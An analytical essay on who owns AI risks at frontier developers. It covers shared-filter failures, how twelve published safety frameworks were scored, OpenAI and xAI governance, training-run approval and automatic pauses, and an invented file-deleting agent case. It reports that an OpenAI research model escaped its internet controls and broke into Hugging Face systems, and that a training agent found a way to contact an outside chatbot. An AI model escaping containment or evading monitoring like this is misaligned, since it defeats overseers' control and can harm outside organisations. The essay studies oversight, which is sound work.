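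Dividing the work by claim gives each owner a statement that an independent reviewer can test, but the combined risk must also stay within the overall limit. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more. Suppose four owners each cover a different route to such an event, and each shows that their route stays just under that limit. The total could then be almost 4 in 10 million, so the system would fail the overall test even though every owner had met their target. Someone has to give each route a share of the limit and check the sum.

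Interactions also need separate attention. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends assessing whether each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then whether several could together. Feakins and colleagues go further, objecting to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining because decisions at one stage affect the rest.

Dividing hazards by risk domain is the best starting point of the four, because it keeps attention on who could be harmed and puts an expert in charge. Safeguards that serve several domains then need their own owners. Claims are better assigned to action owners, who gather the supporting evidence. Someone must also be responsible for each model as a whole, including how its risk compares with that of models several releases back.

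### Four hazards and one filter

A simple calculation shows why these extra owners are needed. Suppose a developer's log lists four hazards: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and stalking. All four rely on the same filter to block harmful requests. On one day in ten, users have a trick that gets any request past the filter, so each hazard owner correctly writes "10 per cent" in the log.

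The four owners rely on the same filter, so when it fails, all four safeguards fail together. The chance of this on any given day is 10 per cent, which amounts to about 36 days a year. If the owners assume that their safeguards fail independently, they will put the chance at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or about one day in 27 years, which is a thousand times too low.

No row contains a mistake. Sharing a filter reduces the chance that at least one hazard is unprotected on a given day, from 34 per cent with four independent filters (1 − 0.9⁴) to 10 per cent. But when the shared filter fails, all four hazards are unprotected at once, so the biological owner may be counting on the cyber team's help on a day when the cyber team has its own emergency.

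Buying four filters would only partly solve this. Suppose each still fails on 10 per cent of days, and a tenth of those failures come from a trick that defeats all four. All four will then fail together on about 1 per cent of days, which is still 100 times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

Different kinds of safeguard can share a weakness as well. In the model that Carlucci and colleagues built, the same policy function sets the agent's permissions, the code review requirements and the thresholds for alerts. Pressure to work faster could loosen all of them at once. Staff might grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. The researchers inferred this from public documents and have not confirmed that it happens at any company.

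The filter therefore needs one owner, with the budget to maintain it and the duty to tell all four hazard owners when its failure rate changes. None of the four should be able to alter it alone. The fraud owner, for example, might want to relax it after complaints from legitimate customers, without realising how that would affect the biological risk.

The person responsible for the whole model should own the combined risk. That person needs authority over the filter's owner and the four hazard owners, and the power to hold back a release. The log should have a separate row for "the filter fails for all four hazards at once", with its own safeguards, such as a way to switch off the riskiest features within an hour. The risk acceptor should see that row before signing, because the rows for the individual hazards don't show this shared failure.

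### Who looks for hazards that nobody has listed?

Someone can own the search for hazards that nobody has thought of yet, even though those hazards can't be managed until they are found. That person needs staff, access to the model and the right to add a hazard to the register without a risk owner's consent. Leaving the search to the domain owners would be a mistake, because the owner of biological risks, for example, will mostly look for biological hazards and has little reason to welcome more work.

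Analysts can search for these hazards systematically, as Carlucci and colleagues did with methods that other industries use to find accidents in which every component works. For instance, they considered what would happen if staff correctly decided to shut down an agent but approved the order too late to prevent harm. They acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same material.

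That variation is a reason to use two teams, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both have missed. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to miss the obscure ones, so the real number is probably higher. Even so, it is more useful for a risk acceptor to know that at least five hazards are probably missing than to know only that the teams found no others.

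The developer can reasonably hold the search owner responsible for the breadth of the search and for what happens to each finding, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for every surprise. A new hazard should stay with the search owner until a risk owner formally takes it on, so that someone is always responsible for each hazard in the log.

### The problem of many hands

Dividing the work among more people also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a failure. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent that works through plugins, describes how the agent might send confidential information to the wrong group. The user's instruction may have been vague, the agent may have planned badly, a plugin may have retrieved the wrong file, or someone may have configured the system to allow the message. When all of these contribute, the people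 responsible for each part can blame the others.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Blaming whoever is at the top, or everybody collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility. Machine learning makes the problem worse. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points to the long chain of people who design, train, evaluate and monitor a model, and the general-purpose toolkits they borrow from others. Their contributions also merge inside the model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that a model's refusal can draw at once on its training data, people's rankings of answers and a written constitution, so no contributor could have produced it alone.

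In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) nevertheless rejects several common excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excused one person, it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive can be responsible for an error they didn't foresee if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely. By the same standard, the filter's owner can be responsible even if they didn't predict the exact trick that defeated it.

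Even after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm may far exceed what any of them did wrong. Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. They should be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because much of the relevant knowledge comes from friendly colleagues inside the organisation. As Thompson admits, the proposal also involves more people, though their responsibilities are more precisely defined.

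Naming a risk owner solves part of the problem in the same way, by settling who must act while there is still time to prevent the harm. It doesn't make that person the sole cause of what follows, and it shouldn't excuse the engineer who ignored a warning or the executive who refused to pay for a fix.

Naming an owner can also misplace blame. *The Conscience Fallacy* discusses the "moral crumple zone", a term for cases in which a human operator is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. If the filter's owner can't see the test results, change the settings or delay a release, they are in the same position, and by naming them the developer has only decided in advance whom to blame.

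## Whom do frontier AI developers name in their safety frameworks?

Outsiders can't easily check whether a frontier developer has risk owners, or whether those owners could change a filter or delay a release. Developers don't generally publish their hazard logs, so the main public evidence is each company's safety framework. Most of these frameworks describe how the company decides whether to release a model, but few name anyone who owns a risk before and after that decision.

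### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. They gave reasons for each score and quoted relevant passages from the frameworks where they found any. All twelve companies had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework, and had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published a framework.

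Criterion 4.1.1 measures whether a company has "clearly defined risk owners for every key risk identified and tracked". Ideally, the framework specifies the ultimate owner of each risk. At a minimum, it should state that the company has designated responsible executives as risk owners. A framework scores 0 per cent if it doesn't mention the subject, 50 per cent if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 per cent if its coverage is exemplary.

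The table below compares these scores with those for another criterion, whether the company has a clear protocol for deciding to develop or release a model. It also includes earlier risk-owner scores for five companies, published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

| Company | Risk owners, July 2025 | Risk owners, December 2025 | Release decisions, December 2025 |
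|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | – | 75% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | – | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon | – | 25% | 75% |
| xAI | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Cohere | – | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | – | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | – | 0% | 50% |
| Naver | – | 0% | 50% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk owners, while ten scored at least 50 per cent on release decisions. In the example from the invented hazard log, a reader could often learn how the company would approve the office agent, but not that Helen Marsh was responsible for its wrongful deletions. Companies may find the approval easier to describe because it happens at a known time with senior people present, whereas an owner's work is spread over months and produces little to announce.

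Readers can infer almost nothing about a company's risk owners from its overall score. The risk-owner criterion makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which makes up a quarter of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total. It therefore counts for about 1.6 per cent of the total. OpenAI came second overall with 10 per cent on risk owners, and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, came third with 0 per cent. Microsoft had the best risk-owner score but tied for sixth place overall.

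### What the scores can't show

Stelling and colleagues scored documents and did not examine what happens inside the companies. A developer with an owner for every hazard would score 0 per cent if its framework never mentioned them, and a developer could score well even if it left the posts in its framework empty. Developers sometimes fail to keep their published promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers still think it fair to take the documents at face value, because outsiders are supposed to be able to hold companies to them.

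The researchers drew their criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which three of them had helped to write, so they also measured the companies partly against their own ideas. They describe the framework as an aspirational benchmark. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, but this evidently didn't improve G42's result on risk owners.

The individual scores also depend on judgement. Anthropic's risk-owner score rose from 25 to 50 per cent between July and December 2025, but the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed dated from May, so the scorers had probably changed their minds about the same text. A difference of one step on the scale is therefore weak evidence that one company is better than another, or that a company has improved. The fall in xAI's score from 75 to 25 per cent is more informative, because xAI had rewritten its framework in the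 meantime.

Several frameworks have changed since they were scored. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, OpenAI published an additional framework in May, and xAI revised its framework in December 2025 and June 2026. A 2026 revision of the SaferAI paper notes Anthropic's new policy but keeps the score for the old one.

### Executives, officers and committees

Microsoft earned the highest score for risk owners because it delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. According to Stelling and colleagues, it was the only company to designate risk owners explicitly. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but it scored only 25 per cent for having an executive risk officer because its framework doesn't clearly define the job. The delegation is more useful than the title because a risk owner needs authority that other managers will recognise.

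Anthropic concentrated responsibility in one post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, this was a member of staff "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making sure the policy worked. The officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, reviewed major contracts, interpreted the policy in doubtful cases and monitored whether it had enough resources. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer.

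The officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model was safely below a dangerous level of capability and, if it wasn't, whether the safeguards were good enough. If they chose to proceed, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

These substantial powers made the officer partly a risk owner and partly a risk acceptor. The role resembled that of the British duty holder, but had no separate chain of command to protect the officer from commercial pressure. It also put every catastrophic risk under one person, who would need to rely on others to follow each hazard closely.

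The scorers gave Anthropic 50 per cent for risk owners because it was unclear from the policy whether the officer owned all AI-related risks. They also gave it 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, although they define that role as one that should not own the risks. A clearer description of the officer's role should have raised one score and lowered the other. The duties described here come from the 2025 policy, which Version 3 replaced in February 2026.

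Google DeepMind scored 0 per cent for risk owners, for a management risk committee and for an executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues quote a sentence from its framework, under which the company's safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Somebody has to read the monitoring results and judge whether they are bad enough to act on, but the sentence omits that person.

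Google DeepMind's scores for two other parts of governance fell to 10 per cent in the SaferAI paper. In the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, it had 90 per cent for a committee that advises management on risk and 50 per cent for oversight bodies outside the board. Its score for sharing information with industry and government rose from 10 to 50 per cent. Google DeepMind had published a revised framework in September 2025, which may explain the changes, and it may still have the bodies that earned the earlier scores.

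Meta scored 75 per cent for its release protocol but only 10 per cent for risk owners, and the scorers found a reference to a specific leadership team instead of a risk committee. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. Whether the commitment applies therefore depends in large part on who judges whether the model's help is unique. An owner for each scenario could gather evidence for that judgement before the leadership team meets.

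At Amazon, the team that tests a model must report any dangerous result to the senior vice-president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards. The scorers gave Amazon 25 per cent because its framework identifies these decision-makers but doesn't make any of them the risk owner. Each of the three recipients could assume that another was following up the report, as with Nimrod, where three organisations were reassured by one another's involvement. The vice-president has the most control over the model, and probably the strongest wish to release it.

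Some companies with no published risk owners have strong committees. G42 scored 90 per cent for a governance board on which its top lawyer and its head of technology risk sit with two executives in charge of responsible AI. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent for its oversight. A working group chooses which issues to send to Naver's board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Both arrangements help an issue reach senior people once somebody has raised it, but neither company's framework makes an individual responsible for noticing it.

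The companies could improve fairly easily by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion. For governance, that score would be 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent, the widest gap among their four areas. Researchers still have to invent good tests for some AI risks, but a company can assign a risk to an executive without any scientific progress.

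### How xAI's promise changed

xAI, the developer of Grok, came closest to promising an owner for each area of risk. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, from February 2025, the company wrote that it would "intend to designate risk owners" to reduce Grok's risks proactively. It gave the example of one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber risks and loss of control.

Even this promise was limited, because xAI presented the three owners as an example of what it intended to do, and the draft applied only to future models that the company had not begun to develop. But an outsider could have used the draft to ask who owned Grok's cyber risks. xAI would then have had to name someone, admit that the position was vacant, or explain why it had chosen a different arrangement.

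xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, no longer includes the three areas. It uses the present tense to say that the company "integrate[s] the approach of designating risk owners", including by giving people responsibility for risks it has identified. This sounds more settled than the draft but is harder to check, because xAI could satisfy the new wording with any two employees, however junior, and leave a whole area without an owner.

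xAI loosened other commitments in the same part of the document. In the draft, it would "immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies of an imminent threat. By August, it "may notify" them if it decided that this was warranted. The draft also committed xAI to shutting down a system temporarily if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. In August this became something xAI "may" do. With so much left to discretion, it matters more who has to make the decision, and xAI had become less specific about that too.

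xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, gave the risk owners new duties. They had to monitor for critical incidents and imminent threats through internal tests, automatic alerts and public comments on the social network X, and carry out periodic audits to enforce the framework. The monitoring duty was an improvement because it gave the owners work to do between releases. The audits were a weaker safeguard because owners could be auditing their own work.

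xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops the audit duty and moves the clause on risk owners to a section on incident reporting. The owners still have to reduce identified risks and watch for incidents, now also using reports from employees, users and downstream companies. The framework adds harmful manipulation and separates cyberattacks from other weapons, which brings the main areas of risk to four. xAI doesn't assign an owner to any of them or say which posts the owners hold.

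xAI proposed an owner for each area in its draft safety framework but left this out of every later version. All four versions include risk owners, but the clause never gives them power to spend money or hold back a release. It therefore makes them accountable without the authority that the standard definition of a risk owner also includes.

### OpenAI's two companies and a board

Section 6 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is called "Allocation of responsibility for risk management". It assigns responsibility to legal entities and doesn't mention any individual or post. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

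Section 6 identifies the company that would have to answer to California, which helps a regulator more than it helps OpenAI's own staff. If an engineer found that a new model could disable a customer's security software, the engineer could not learn from section 6 which colleague must get the problem fixed.

OpenAI's framework names individual posts in section 7, which covers changes to the document. The head of safety systems, head of preparedness, chief information security officer, chief compliance officer and general counsel can propose updates, as can the Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership. The framework doesn't assign any of these officers one of its four categories of risk, which are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are still plausible risk owners, and the chief information security officer,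 for instance, might well own the risk of model theft.

OpenAI refers readers to its *Preparedness Framework* for further detail on deployment. Together, the two documents explain who advises on a release and who approves it, which is consistent with OpenAI's high score for release decisions. OpenAI's September 2026 safety-case guidelines assign some further duties to individual staff.

The lack of an owner matters most after an incident. Under the May framework, OpenAI's response teams investigate incidents, and the company may hold a retrospective to "address open action items". Each item needs an action owner, and the overall risk still needs a risk owner. OpenAI may well assign these people internally, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

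xAI's latest governance section closely resembles OpenAI's section 6. Both OpenAI and xAI refer to "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". Both then mention managing risks across a model's lifecycle and continuing legal and compliance reviews. Almost any company could publish those sentences without changing how it works. They commit the developer to having some structure, but an outsider couldn't use them to tell a good one from a bad one.

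### Should companies publish their owners?

The main reason to publish risk owners is to let outsiders see gaps. If xAI listed an owner for each of its four areas of risk, anyone could see whether it had found one for harmful manipulation when it added that area. Outsiders could also see changes, so a developer that removed its cyber owner from the list would at least have to expect questions. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

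Publishing risk owners' names could also help people outside the company who find a hazard. A hospital whose AI assistant starts inventing drug doses needs to reach somebody who can act, and a general support address may not be enough. But the hospital doesn't need the owner's name, because a monitored address for the owner of medical risks would do, and would still work when the owner was on holiday.

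Naming the employees responsible for models carries dangers. People angry about a model's behaviour or refusals might harass them, and thieves and foreign intelligence services could use the names to choose whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Companies can limit the damage one compromised employee could do, though this protects the model more than the employee. OpenAI, for example, lists approval by several people among its controls on access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

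Names also go out of date. Suppose a company publishes the names of four risk owners once a year, and each has a one-in-three chance of leaving or changing jobs before the next edition. The chance that at least one name is wrong by then is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent. The company could keep a web page up to date instead, but every change would draw attention to a departure that might have nothing to do with safety.

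Lawyers may also object that naming a risk owner could create legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company might be at risk if it promises a cyber owner and leaves the post vacant for six months, but probably not if it promises only "governance structures". The researchers accept that detailed commitments can create legal exposure, but see this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. They are right about the purpose of frameworks, though fining companies for breaking specific promises gives them a reason to make vague ones.

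Publishing risk owners' roles but keeping most of their names internal would address the strongest arguments on both sides. The public could see that each risk had an owner, how senior the owner was and whether they could delay a release. Boards, auditors and regulators could see the names in confidence. Similarly, xAI's December 2025 framework allows the company to redact other safety information it publishes and give unredacted versions to vetted testers or government agencies.

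Publishing a job title instead of a name doesn't completely hide who holds the job, since anyone can look up a large company's chief information security officer. But people in such jobs are usually public figures already, and often have some protection. A biologist several levels below them who manages a particular pathogen hazard is more exposed and has less to gain from publicity. The company could publish the job title of the senior person accountable for biological risk and keep the biologist's name in the hazard log.

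Security is a poor reason for companies to withhold job titles as well as names, because they already publish job titles for other purposes. Amazon lists three whose holders receive reports of dangerous test results, G42 lists four whose holders sit on its governance board, and OpenAI lists five whose holders may propose changes to its framework. OpenAI could publish a table listing a job title for each of its four risk categories and what the holder is allowed to stop.

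## What does an accountable leader do when a model is approved?

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 make the senior leader in charge of a training run, such as a head or vice-president of research, accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). OpenAI has also described what several leaders may stop in training runs. The guidelines cover training, not release, and OpenAI was still putting them into effect when it published them.

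Training needs its own approval because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge during development. The institute isn't trying to impose requirements, so developers are left to write their own.

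### How a training run gets approved

The guidelines apply to frontier reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. OpenAI thinks a team should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run.

The training team writes the safety case, which explains how the team will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. According to 卜, the report contains objections and a separate estimate of the risk.

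The separate estimate is the most useful part of the dissent, because the team can easily answer a list of objections one by one without changing its conclusion. If the team puts the chance that an agent reaches the internet during the run at 1 in 1,000 and the dissenter puts it at 1 in 20, the leaders who read both documents have to ask why the estimates differ by a factor of 50.

The safety case then goes to several senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound.

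After approval, the leader responsible for the run remains accountable for it, and OpenAI counts this work in the leader's performance review. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. Staff must also have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

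OpenAI expects to revise these rules and is working on a framework to codify them. The rules are evidence of what the company intends, but not of how often a leader has vetoed a run or how good the dissents are.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

According to OpenAI's account of the later stages, published on 18 November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use or from staff use to public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

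When OpenAI approves a model for staff use, the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. Before public release, the company runs more tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and re-examines the alerts from staff use. A risk owner would be useful here, because someone has to make sure that those alerts reach the people reviewing the release, perhaps months later.

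日本時事新聞 does not describe a leader who answers for these stages the way one answers for a training run. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, "may" check the decision at each stage, and the board's committee oversees the process.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group receives a report on a model's capabilities before release. If the model needs safeguards against severe harm, the group receives a second report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

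The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision. That person accepts any residual risk and is responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework. The leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and can decide without the group's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision.

In hazard-log terms, the chief executive is the risk acceptor and the Safety Advisory Group is an adviser. Under the September guidelines, the head of safety could veto a training run, but the framework gives that person no stated power to stop the release of the resulting model. The framework is 17 months older than the guidelines, so OpenAI may have changed its practice since. If it hasn't, the check is weaker at release, when the most people could be hurt.

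The person with formal authority may also delegate much of the work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) recounts a New York Times investigation in which OpenAI employees said that the president and the chief information security officer made many day-to-day security decisions and that the chief executive was not deeply involved. These decisions were about security rather than releases, and delegation is normal in a large company. But when a chief executive delegates the power to accept a risk, the approval record should state who used it.

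The board's power to reverse a decision depends on how much its members know. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, warns that the nonprofit that oversees the company may lack the staff and access to do so properly, though it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

Other developers have assigned the decision differently. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided together. At Google DeepMind, governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). A council can bring together more expertise than one executive, but Google DeepMind lists three possible councils joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them would have to refuse a bad plan.

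### Several vetoes and one owner

Giving several leaders a veto protects against one leader's blind spot or ambition. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw, and each of three leaders has a 60 per cent chance of noticing it. If they review the case independently, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent.

Having three leaders review a safety case helps less if each relies on the other two. If they skim it, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, all three will miss the flaw about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). That is barely better than one careful reader, who would miss it 40 per cent of the time. A simple remedy is to make each leader write down, before seeing the others' views, which claim in the safety case they find weakest and why they would still let the run go ahead.

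Vetoes can also block sound runs. If three leaders each wrongly veto one sound run in 20, independently of one another, together they will block about 14 per cent of them (1 − 0.95³). Leaders who know this may save their vetoes for extreme cases and let doubtful ones through.

The chief scientist can veto a run because its monitoring is poor, but the accountable leader still has to find engineers to improve the monitoring and decide when it is good enough to resubmit the run. Having one owner and several people who can veto is therefore better than having only an owner or only vetoers, as long as the owner can't override a veto.

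In OpenAI's version, the leaders who answer for runs and the leaders who review them both include heads and vice-presidents of research. If the same person answers for a run and reviews it, a panel of three has only two members who didn't already want it to go ahead. The accountable leader should keep the power to stop the run, but the company shouldn't count that leader's approval as an independent check.

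The dissenter also needs some independence. Someone from another team may still work under the same vice-president, and would then not be an independent reviewer in the strict sense.

### An owner who also wants to ship

A research vice-president usually wants the run to succeed, and often has a deadline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the July incident to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the article, the executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI took no extra safety measures in response.

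Under the September guidelines, a warning like that could go into a dissent report, and the training team would have to answer it in writing. But the guidelines can't ensure that anyone has time to write a good report. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

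OpenAI's leaders do sometimes refuse to release a model. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company abandoned a release in September 2026. But this came weeks after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when a release would have been unusually hard to defend. A refusal without a recent incident would be better evidence of how the approval process works.

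An accountable leader also needs the authority to spend money on safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new controls require 20 per cent more computing during development. On a hypothetical $50 million run, that would be $10 million. A leader who can veto the run but can't authorise the $10 million must either cancel a project that colleagues have worked on for months or let it run with too little monitoring. The company can avoid this by agreeing in advance how much the leader may spend on safeguards, and how long they may delay a run, without asking anyone.

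OpenAI uses performance reviews to make safety matter to the leader's career. This can work, but not if the review mainly punishes disasters. Suppose a leader expects a bonus for finishing on time and thinks cutting a corner has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious incident. The penalty for an incident would have to be 50 times the bonus to offset it, and no performance review can take away that much. A leader whose review suffers after every incident also has a reason to describe incidents as minor.

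It makes more sense for the company to assess what it can observe even if nothing goes wrong, such as whether the team answered the dissent properly and whether the leader reported bad test results early. A leader who stops a run for a good reason should do at least as well in the review as one who finishes on time.

Performance reviews can also silence critics. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts demotion and isolation among the forms of retaliation against staff who raise concerns, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exclusion is reasonable, since raising a concern shouldn't protect poor work, but it means that a dissenter who gets a bad review six months later would struggle to prove that the dissent was the reason. The accountable leader should therefore have no say in the dissenter's review.

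In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its work on safety cases. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and the disputes it describes concern contact with outside organisations and access to an executive's email, not a dissent report. But staff who are unsure what might get them dismissed are unlikely to volunteer for the job of criticising a vice-president's project.

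### What an automatic pause can do

Even a conscientious owner will sometimes be asleep or on a flight when a run should be stopped, and may hesitate to stop an expensive run because they will have to explain the decision to colleagues. An automatic pause stops the run without waiting for anyone to act, and whoever wants to continue has to justify it.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows the value of this and its limits. An OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

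A pause triggered by an unacknowledged alert would probably not have helped, because someone responded almost at once and the delay came after that. OpenAI now has a rule better suited to that problem, under which a job stops automatically as soon as monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control fails, the output of frontier models in research also stops.

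A deadline for acknowledging alerts is still useful in the many cases where no automatic rule can tell whether the behaviour is dangerous. But if a run produces 40 high-priority alerts a day and staff miss the deadline for one in 200, the run will pause about once every five days. Tired engineers will start acknowledging alerts without reading them, or ask for fewer to count as high priority. Someone outside the training team should therefore own the alert settings and check a sample of the acknowledgements.

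Restarting also takes a person, because pausing a run doesn't reveal what went wrong or whether a fix is adequate. The accountable leader has to investigate and propose a restart. If that leader could also approve it alone, the pause might be very short, so the leaders who could have vetoed the original run should decide whether to restart.

### The file-deleting agent comes up for approval

In early March, the invented office agent comes up for approval. Piotr Wolski has built the recovery folder, and Helen Marsh, the risk owner, submits the safety case and the hazard log because she wants to release the agent to every customer. The improved agent made no wrongful deletions in 6,000 new trial runs, and the folder restored all 50 test files. By the rule of thumb used earlier, there could still be up to about 50 wrongful deletions a day at 100,000 tasks a day.

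The independent reviewer, Ruth Tanner, works in internal audit and doesn't report to Marsh. She accepts the test results but disputes Marsh's conclusion. The original problem involved files that nobody had touched for a year, and only 1,200 of the 6,000 runs used folders with such files. No failures in 1,200 runs puts the rate in those folders below 3/1,200, or 1 in 400. Tanner also found that 60 per cent of trial customers' tasks involved old folders. The tests therefore can't rule out an overall rate of 0.6 × 1/400, or 0.15 per cent, which would mean 150 wrongful deletions a day. The agent failed at that same rate in the first trials, before anyone tried to fix the problem.

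Tanner's other objection is that the recovery folder keeps files for only 30 days. Many businesses look at old records only when they prepare their quarterly accounts, by which time the files would be gone.

Marsh agrees to keep deleted files for 120 days and can pay for this from her own budget. She thinks the estimate of 150 wrongful deletions a day is far too pessimistic, because the engineers have fixed the cause, but she can't prove it with the runs she has. She proposes a smaller release while Wolski runs more trials. At 5,000 tasks a day, even Tanner's rate would mean at most about eight wrongful deletions a day. The chief operating officer, Ingrid Falk, is senior to Marsh and gets no bonus for the launch. Falk accepts the risk of the smaller release for 90 days and signs the following record.

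| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 3 March | Release to selected customers, with a limit of 5,000 tasks a day |
| Risk owner | Helen Marsh, director of office products |
| Reviewer's objections | Ruth Tanner: too few trials in old folders; 30 days is too short for customers who check records quarterly |
| Owner's reply | The recovery folder will keep files for 120 days; full release will wait for more trials |
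| Residual risk | Up to about 8 wrongful deletions a day, mostly recoverable |
| Risk acceptor | Ingrid Falk, chief operating officer |
| Conditions | The agent asks before deleting any file untouched for a year; Piotr Wolski completes 6,000 trial runs in old folders by 15 May |
| Automatic pause | The agent loses permission to delete if customers report more than 8 wrongful deletions in a day, or if nobody acknowledges a report within an hour |
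| Expiry | 1 June, or the day the underlying model changes, if that is sooner |

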